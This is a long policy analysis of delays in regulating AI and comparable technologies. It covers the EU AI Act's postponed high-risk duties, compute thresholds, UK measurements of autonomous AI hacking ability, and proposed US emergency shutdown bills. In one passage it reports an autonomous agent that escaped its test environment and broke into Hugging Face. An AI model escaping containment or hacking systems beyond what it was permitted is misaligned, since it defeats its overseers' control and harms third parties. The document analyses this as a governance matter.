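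The Commission's first yearly assessment of Article 5 and Annex III was due in August 2025, and the second a year later. In June 2025, as part of a consultation on the high-risk rules, the Commission asked the public whether either list needed changes. The conclusions of the two assessments remain unconfirmed. The Commission's November proposal did not include a ban on undressing apps, so if the first assessment recommended one, the Commission did not act on it. The preamble to the Omnibus mentions the duty to review Article 5, but it justifies the ban by developments since 2024 rather than by a review's findings.

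The Omnibus added no uses to Annex III, but it narrowed the high-risk rules for products. For example, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's ordinary rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law.

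It is also unconfirmed whether the Commission has added a use to Annex III by delegated act. An addition would have had little effect so far, because the duties attached to the annex do not yet apply. If the Commission added a use in December 2026 and nobody objected, the entry would take effect in March 2027, but providers would not have to meet the high-risk requirements for about another nine months.

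| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Postponement | Time from the 2021 impact assessment to the new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | 6 years and 7 months |
| Safety components and regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months | 7 years and 3 months |

The delays in the last column are counted from 21 April 2021, when the Commission published its impact assessment with the proposal for the Act. The assessment is the closest thing to a formal risk assessment of the whole list, but it is not precise. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in it or in the Commission's later guidelines. Even under the original dates, the delay would have been more than five years, much longer than for any of the EU drug listings.

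### Missing standards and unready authorities

The preamble to the Omnibus gives two main reasons for the postponement. Technical standards were late, and member states had not set up the authorities and testing bodies that the system needs.

Standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example. Standards bodies turn such requirements into procedures that engineers can follow, and authorities presume that a company following an official standard complies with the Act. Without a standard, each company has to decide what "appropriate" means and risk the authorities disagreeing. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date.

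Part of the difficulty is scientific. Levy and Perl compare AI with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation. Engineers design and test against that figure. The AI Act gives no comparable figure, and nobody has agreed on one for a program that ranks job applicants. Levy and Perl propose that an authority set the acceptable failure rate and that statistical tests then check whether a system meets it. Their tests measure how a system copes with random disturbances, so they would not show whether its decisions are fair.

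The Commission's guidance was late too. Article 6 required the Commission to explain by 2 February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, but the guidelines were still a draft in July, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Companies need the guidelines because Article 6 lets a provider treat a system whose use is listed in Annex III as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers could choose a method of calculating risk that gives them the result they want, which they call "risk hacking".

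In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Cuatrecasas reports that both Parliament and the Council rejected this mechanism in favour of fixed dates. They chose the Commission's latest dates, so companies can plan for a known day, but the duties will not begin earlier even if the standards are ready sooner.

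### The critics' reply

European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, called the Commission's wider package a major rollback of digital protections. The basic complaint is that people assessed by AI systems for jobs, benefits or asylum will wait longer for safeguards that the EU has already decided they need. The risks have not become smaller since 2024, and the people affected did not cause the delay. Governments failed to appoint authorities on time and then voted in the Council to postpone the rules.

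The postponement also has a lasting effect, because the high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a program for screening job applications in November 2027 can go on selling it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements, while a competitor that launches a similar program in January 2028 has to meet them from the start. The cut-off was originally August 2026, so providers have gained sixteen months in which to launch exempt systems. Many exemptions may not last long, because companies update AI products often, but providers now have a reason to avoid major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

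The Commission has a fair answer to part of this. If the duties had begun in August 2026, many companies would have had no standard to follow, and some countries would have had no authority to supervise them. There might also have been too few approved bodies to carry out the outside checks that the law requires for some systems. Companies that tried to comply would have paid for work that later standards might have made useless, while facing little risk of a penalty if they had done nothing.

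This argument is much stronger for the technical requirements than for the other postponed duties. An employer does not need an engineering standard to tell its workers that it will use a high-risk system on them, so the legislators could have kept duties like this one on the old timetable. They also set no consequence for another delay. In the preamble, they ask the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, but a preamble is not binding, and the standards bodies and member states have already missed deadlines once.

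Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who argue that the Act's risk categories are fixed in advance and too rigid, and that providers largely certify themselves. This criticism would remain valid even if the duties began immediately. The Commission can partly address it by amending Annex III to add or remove uses without a new law. But it can only add uses within the annex's eight areas, and it has to compare their risks with those of uses already listed, which nobody has measured.

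### General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations

The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates. Developers of these models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test the model (including by simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

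The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It considers the model's size, training data, abilities and number of users, among other criteria in an annex. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the Commission to act by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs on the list. The Commission can then demand information from the developer and evaluate the model. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. A developer must wait at least six months after designation before asking for a new assessment.

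Training DeepSeek's V3 took only about a third of the operations in the EU threshold, so the threshold alone would not have covered it despite its strong test results. But if the panel had considered V3 or its successor R1 dangerous, it could have alerted the Commission, which could have designated the model based on its abilities. The American entry on model weights had no such way to correct the main weakness of a compute threshold.

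By early December 2026 there was no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below the threshold or of the panel sending an alert, but the Commission does not have to announce every alert. The absence of designations would in any case mean little for the largest models, because models above the threshold are listed without one.

The Omnibus did not change the threshold, which Levy and Perl still give as 10²⁵. Negotiators agreed on this number in December 2023, and the duties began about 20 months later. If the computation used for the largest models doubled every six months, as Epoch AI estimated, it grew about tenfold over those 20 months. The entry still covered every larger model, whereas an entry that named a specific model might have become useless. But it now covers far more models than at first. GPT-4 was the only publicly known model above 10²⁵ in early 2023, and Epoch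 AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025.

The Commission may eventually have to raise the threshold to avoid spending time on models that are no longer among the most capable. It can do so by delegated act, so the change would take at least three months after adoption unless Parliament and the Council both agreed earlier not to object. Lowering the threshold to catch models such as V3 would also catch many harmless ones, so it is better to designate models like V3 individually.

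Developers can still offer a model on this list in the EU. Claude Fable 5, for example, was very probably above the threshold, so Anthropic would have had to test it and report serious incidents, but could still have offered it to European customers. If the Commission found a serious risk, it could order a developer to reduce it or, under Article 93, to restrict or withdraw the model.

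## Autonomous cyberattack capability: assessed in 2026, with no federal listing yet

No US federal control list has an entry for AI models that can carry out cyberattacks without human help, although the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has been estimating how fast this ability grows since November 2025. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified its model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety rules. As of 4 December, Congress had several bills before it but had passed none, so any figure for the listing delay is a lower bound.

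### Measuring attacks in expert hours

AISI explained its method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. It gives models self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting security weaknesses, and it estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. The result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

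In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. In February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 at the slower rate and about 94 at the faster one.

Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend, partly because its tasks have become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth after AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI sets that limit to keep results comparable over time, but acknowledges that the limit leads it to underestimate what the models can do.

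The growth estimate seems fairly solid. The February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the software-task results of METR, a research non-profit. The safety research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 for offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But Lyptus used METR's method, so a flaw in that method would affect both results.

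AISI also runs longer tests on simulated company networks. The model starts with access to a small, undefended network and must complete a series of attack steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on the other network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but the results show that both can complete a long attack. It is not known how they would perform against a company with a working security team, so AISI is adding active defences to its tests.

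The earlier version of Mythos Preview had not completed both networks. A model's abilities can therefore change considerably while its name stays the same, which would be a problem for any entry that named individual models.

### Is this a risk assessment?

AISI measured cyberattack capability but did not estimate how likely attacks are or how much damage they would do. It did conclude that there was "a growing potential for AI cyber capabilities to translate into tangible risks". This is close to a formal risk assessment, but it comes from the British government and concerns British organisations.

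OpenAI's classification is a stronger claim about what a model can do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. AISI's networks, by contrast, had no defenders. But OpenAI was judging its own product by its own criteria, and the classification creates duties only for OpenAI, which can rewrite the framework at any time.

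| Count starts at | Time without a federal entry by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AISI's first growth estimate, November 2025 | 12 to 13 months |
| AISI's published results, May 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| OpenAI's "Critical" classification, 1 September 2026 | 94 days |

The US government has published no comparable assessment of its own.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agent had escaped its test environment during an internal evaluation of its hacking ability.

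Two days later, members of the House of Representatives introduced both of the main bills on emergency powers. Work on both had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from early June, and the printed text of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. But the break-in gave the sponsors a real case to cite. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who wrote the Kill Switch bill, argued in August that Congress had to pass it that year because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks (Rep. Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In mid-September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

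### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the abandoned export control on model weights. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

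- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

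In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The state amended it in early 2026 to bring its definitions close to California's, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, which was the closest any of these laws came to listing a capability.

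Illinois legislators passed SB 315 shortly before the June 2026 federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as a closely related frontier safety statute. The bill's exact definitions and starting date remain unconfirmed.

Under the California and New York laws, the compute threshold determines which developers have duties, and the definition of catastrophic risk determines what they must write about. Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into well-defended networks. In California, it must publish how it assesses and reduces that risk, and it must not make false statements about the risk. It can still release the model if its own framework allows it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the federal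 government to close this gap by setting minimum standards for these frameworks (ARI (2026)).

States that want to go further can meet federal opposition. A Utah bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. The White House had written to the Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

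### Who could stop a model, and on what evidence

Four federal proposals take quite different approaches to a model with dangerous cyber abilities.

| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence needed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination of an imminent catastrophic risk; a written finding for a final order | Binds on delivery |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Determination that an incident has occurred | An appeal does not suspend the order |
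| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Nobody can block a release | Tests by the National Security Agency | Access at least 21 days before release |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Depends on the court |

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as California's but adds help with cyber weapons. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order to suspend or restrict a model, or only certain uses or users of it. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger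 was too close to wait.

A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. In that time the developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would need a written finding with facts and reasons. The resulting final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Every order would have to state what would end it. These rules resemble those for temporarily listing drugs, but the periods are much shorter. The bill would also extend an order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

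The main weakness for the developer is that courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The compute threshold may be a more serious weakness for the public. Officials could raise it by regulation but not lower it, so the emergency power could not cover a specialised hacking model trained with compute below the threshold.

The bill's ordinary duties would also start slowly. Officials would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the attacks that models can complete would grow almost sixfold in that year, though the bill requires officials to review the requirements annually.

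The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the Department of Homeland Security to write the first rules within 90 days. Companies would have to keep the technical means to slow down or shut off their systems. The bill covers systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary could order a shutdown after an incident such as interference with a shutdown instruction, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

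In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, the sponsors describe this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The emergency clause is narrower because it requires the Secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred", so a test result like AISI's or a classification like OpenAI's would not be enough. The clause sets no expiry date for an order.

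The bill might not even cover the Hugging Face break-in that made it prominent. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that incidents count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems a company offers to others. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the test ended when the agent attacked a real company, but it would be better to settle this in the bill's text than in court during an emergency.

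Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described his bill on 21 July as requiring government testing of the most advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). The bill comes closest to a list based on capabilities. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that it would cover a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The bill could therefore cover a small but dangerous model and exclude a large harmless one. A board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the tests and regularly revise them.

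However, the bill would only require developers to hand over the model and its weights. They could release it after 21 days even if the agency had found serious dangers or had not finished testing. The bill would turn a voluntary arrangement from the president's June executive order into a requirement, and a company that refused access could face fines of at least $100,000 a day.

Anthropic's proposal sets the highest bar for stopping a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that the company has shared with members of Congress. Outside evaluators would have to report imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Requiring a judge's order would better protect companies from arbitrary shutdowns,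 but the government would have to persuade a court before the model was halted. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since a letter from the department had forced its own models offline in June.

A fifth proposal, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. Hacking ability would therefore be part of the definition of a banned product, and the bill's drafters would face the same problem with security testing as the drafters of the intrusion software entry.

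### A voluntary accord, then an election

In September President Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It is not a listing, because a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

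Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress convenes in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and sponsors have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

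Bipartisan support for the FRONTIER Act has weakened. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days after the outline that the full text had still not appeared.

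Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch bill before the end of the year. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, although House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post. On 4 December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would be included in a final law, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

### Waiting or acting now

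House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump and many of the bills' opponents see American AI as part of a contest with China that slower development might help China win.

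Industry groups mostly argue for one light national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned in March that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". His association estimates that replacing state AI laws with federal rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

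Opponents of early listing can also cite AISI's caveats, including that it has timed only a few experts on its longest tasks. AISI adds that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on using them this way. A ban on the capability would take these tools away from defenders as well as attackers.

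Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, answers that Congress made the mistake of waiting for documented harm before acting on social media. He told Saxena that he also hears the argument about China, but thinks the right response is to work with Chinese researchers on shared tests and ways to verify safety. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, officials who wait may find the models harder to assess.

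The uncertainty in AISI's results is a good reason not to write a number of expert hours into law, but a weak reason to do nothing, because some of AISI's caveats mean the results may understate the danger. The token limit makes models look less capable than they are, and the best models have reached the top of the scale. The need to protect defensive uses is a strong argument against a general ban, but it hardly applies to Warner's bill, which would leave every user's access unchanged. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could restrict a model for the public while security teams continued to use it. The argument about China is harder to assess because its supporters seldom say how long a 21-day test or an audit would delay an American developer.

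## Where the time goes: causes compared

The longest wait came at different points in different cases. The table gives the six dates for each case and the longest interval between two steps. A dash marks a step that has not happened or has no clear date. If a case had no published assessment or proposal, the interval starts at the first official step or, for the Claude models, at their release.

| Case | Public warning | Risk assessment | Proposed entry | Adoption | Control binds | First enforcement | Longest interval |
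|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mephedrone (EU) | – | July 2010 | Oct 2010 | Dec 2010 | Dec 2011 | Varies by country | Adoption to binding, 12 months |
| Intrusion software (US) | 2011 | None published | May 2015 | Oct 2021 | Mar 2022 | None known | Proposal to adoption, 77 months |
| Satellite-image software (US) | – | None published | None | Jan 2020 | Jan 2020 | None known | 2018 Act to adoption, 17 months |
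| AI chips (US) | – | None published | None | Oct 2022 | Oct 2022 | – | First documented step to adoption, 9 months |
| Rented AI chips (US) | – | None published | None | Nov 2026 | Nov 2026 | None known | Request for comments to adoption, 37 months |
| Model weights (US) | – | Feb 2024 | None | Jan 2025 | May 2025 | Never | Assessment to adoption, 11 months |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (US) | – | None published | None | June 2026 | June 2026 | None known | Release to letter, 3 days |
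| Undressing tools (EU) | June 2019 | None cited | Mar 2026 | July 2026 | Dec 2026 | None known | Warning to proposal, 81 months |
| High-risk AI uses (EU) | – | Apr 2021 | Apr 2021 | June 2024 | Dec 2027 | – | Adoption to binding, 42 months |
| AI cyberattack ability (US) | – | Nov 2025 (British) | July 2026 | – | – | – | Assessment to proposal, 8 months so far |

The longest wait came before adoption in the American cases and after adoption in two of the three EU cases. This is partly because the law lets BIS make a rule binding within days, while an EU drug listing needs national legislation and the high-risk duties need technical standards and supervisory authorities.

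### How long other rules take

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the US Government Accountability Office, covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) finished between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took 93 months on average from announcing its work to publishing the final rule, and about 54 of those months passed before it published a proposal. The fastest standard took 15 months and the slowest 19 years.

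Most of the AI controls appear quick compared with these figures, but the two counts start at different points. GAO started counting when OSHA announced its work, which is usually before OSHA has assessed the risk. The delay for the same standards would be shorter if counted from the risk assessment.

Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards. Those nine took 55 months on average, so the other 49 averaged about 100. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because for at least three of the nine Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual steps.

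The auditors found that OSHA takes about 50% longer to adopt rules than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) cites a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, which took about four years to reach a proposal and another year and a half to become final.

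The American list of endangered species resembles the control lists more closely, since adding an animal to it brings legal protection. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) found that the Fish and Wildlife Service finished slightly under 60% of its endangered-species rules within a year of proposing them, compared with nearly all its other rules. The law sets a one-year limit for some of the species decisions, but Yackee and Yackee suspect that the agency could miss it with little consequence.

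Much less data is available for AI laws. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of federal measures that took 435, 445 and 664 days from proposal to enactment. These figures are not an average, and none of the measures is a ban or a licence requirement. One provides AI training for government purchasing staff, and another concerns a fellowship in hydrology.

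Measured from proposal to adoption, the cases are spread widely around these figures:

| Rule or group of rules | Proposal to adoption |
|---|---|
| Mephedrone | 43 days |
| EU ban on undressing tools | About 4 months |
| Three US federal AI measures | 14 to 22 months |
| EPA rules on toxic air pollution | 18 months on average |
| EU high-risk AI uses | 38 months |
| OSHA standards | 39 months on average |
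| Intrusion software in the US | 77 months |

### Causes that hold up a proposal

Disputed evidence mostly delays the proposal, because officials hesitate to write an entry they cannot justify. The clearest example among the drugs is 3-MMC, which a World Health Organization committee failed to agree on in 2016. OSHA has an unusually heavy burden of proof because it must show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each affected industry. Its staff gather much of the data by visiting workplaces whose owners agree to let them in. OSHA can also issue emergency temporary standards, which resemble temporary drug listings, but as of 2012 it had not issued one since 1983 because it found the required evidence too hard to compile.

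Consultation and cost analysis add time before and after the proposal. If OSHA needs an industry survey, designing it and getting approval from the White House budget office takes at least a year. For some rules, OSHA must also convene a panel of small businesses. This takes several months, and OSHA officials think it duplicates the later public hearings. BIS avoided much of this in 2022 by issuing the chip controls as an interim final rule.

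Staff shortages can slow any stage. The best evidence on BIS is in GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). The bureau's funding roughly doubled between the 2013 and 2024 budget years (growing by about half after inflation), and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But 104 of the 182 additional positions went to a new office that deals with foreign threats to communications technology, and most of the rest went to enforcement. Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes regulations and reviews licence applications, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

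The number of licence applications BIS processed rose by 53%, from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023. Using the 2024 staffing figure for both years, that is an increase from about 114 to about 174 applications per Export Administration position, although not everyone there handles applications. The extra applications have probably taken time away from writing new entries, because companies waiting for licences will complain about delays, but no applicant is waiting for a new entry.

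But GAO did not measure that effect, and BIS produced the first chip rule in about nine months without a larger Export Administration. Staffing may help explain why BIS is often slow, but it cannot explain why one rule took nine months and another took 37.

BIS may not know how many people it needs. It last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016 and did not mention that plan in its budget requests after fiscal year 2017. The Commerce Department agreed with GAO's recommendation to make a new plan, but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further.

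Disagreement between agencies seems to have held up the rule on rented chips for much of its 37 months. GAO found that some of the same departments also disagreed over individual licences. Officials at Defense, Energy and State could not easily see everything BIS knew about a foreign buyer, and some recommended refusing an application just to start a dispute procedure that would give them the information. BIS also acknowledged removing conditions that a committee of the departments had agreed on from five licences, because it considered them redundant or irrelevant. These disputes concern licences, but the same four departments also work together on new Section 1758 controls.

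Lobbying probably delays proposals too, but it is very hard to establish when. If a company persuades an official not to start drafting, there may be no public record of the meeting. Most of the lobbying on record was against texts that already existed, and its effect on those is also often unclear. Nvidia opposed the January 2025 chip rule, for example, but the next administration had its own reasons for dropping it.

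### Causes that hold up an agreed text

A faulty definition delays a control's adoption if critics expose the fault beforehand. This happened with intrusion software, where comments and renegotiation took 30½ months. The fault in the chip rule came to light after the control had taken effect, so fixing it did not delay the control.

Waiting for international consensus can delay a listing by a year at a time, as it did for the satellite-image software, which missed two rounds of Wassenaar talks during the pandemic.

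Missing technical standards lengthen the time between a control's adoption and the day it becomes binding. They were one of the two main reasons the EU gave for postponing its high-risk duties. OSHA, by contrast, could start quickly with existing industry and federal standards, which Congress told it in 1970 to adopt within two years without the usual public comments. Hundreds of its requirements still rest on about 200 industry standards. But the law did not require OSHA to keep the standards up to date, and by 2012 the vast majority had never changed, despite decades of new machinery.

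A change of government can waste the time spent on all the earlier steps, as happened with the model weights entry. OSHA spent more than eight years on a standard for ergonomics (the design of work to prevent strain injuries) and published it in November 2000, but Congress then invalidated it.

Priorities can also shift without an election. Experts told GAO that OSHA had delayed several standards when it turned to another. According to Safety+Health's *A delayed process*, former OSHA official Michael Silverstein told a Senate committee that partisan disputes had derailed an attempt in the mid-1990s to set firm priorities.

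Shifting priorities might also explain BIS's long silence on intrusion software. The members agreed on the revised wording during President Trump's first year in office, and BIS issued its rule nine months after President Biden took office. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but BIS never gave a reason for the silence.

### Does procedure slow American rulemaking?

The law itself requires several of the slow steps. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that such requirements had made American rulemaking rigid since the mid-1970s, which legal scholars call ossification. As Yackee and Yackee summarise his reasoning, courts had begun to take a "hard look" at new rules and could strike one down if the agency had not explained it in detail or considered the alternatives. The White House and Congress added reviews and cost analyses. Agencies responded by spending years preparing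 for lawsuits, or by dropping proposals and issuing informal guidance instead.

To test this, Yackee and Yackee collected 2,718 rules that the Interior Department finished between 1950 and 1990. They compared the years before 1976 with the years after, when rulemaking should have been much harder.

| Interior Department rules | To 1975 | 1976 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
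| Final within about 200 days of the proposal | 80% | 40% |
| Final within a year | 90% | 65% |
| Average length of a final National Park Service rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The speed percentages leave out proposals that never became final. Rules clearly took longer in the later period, but the department also finished over 50% more of them each year, and only 17 in the whole data set took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee therefore found only weak evidence of a serious problem. They add that the extra time may have had benefits, since the longer texts explained the department's reasons and answered public comments, though longer explanations don't prove that the rules were better.

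Richard Pierce, another law professor, replied that they had tested the wrong claim. He thinks only the hundred or so rules each year with large economic effects are ossified, and most Interior Department rules are not of that kind. Their study also leaves out the time before a proposal, which in the EPA study was more than twice as long as the time after it. Pierce rejects 1976 as the dividing line, because courts had begun to burden agencies earlier and the Supreme Court removed some of those burdens in 1973 and 1978.

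Other tests mostly favour the sceptics. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, describes a study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and the time a rule took. Another study, of 71 court cases, found that judges who sent rules back did not significantly stop agencies from reaching their goals. An earlier paper by the Yackees, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal rulemaking agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements may even speed rules up, though the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and found that these agencies also issue many rules.

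The OSHA figures partly support both sides. The average time rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s even though requirements had kept accumulating, which does not fit the claim that more procedure always means more delay. But OSHA finished only 10 standards in the 2000s, down from 24 in the 1980s, which is consistent with McGarity's theory that agencies avoid difficult rules. People close to OSHA disagree about the role of the courts. Several experts told the auditors that lost cases had made the agency try to write standards no court could overturn. OSHA officials denied this, saying that "they know they're going to be sued, no matter what", according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*.

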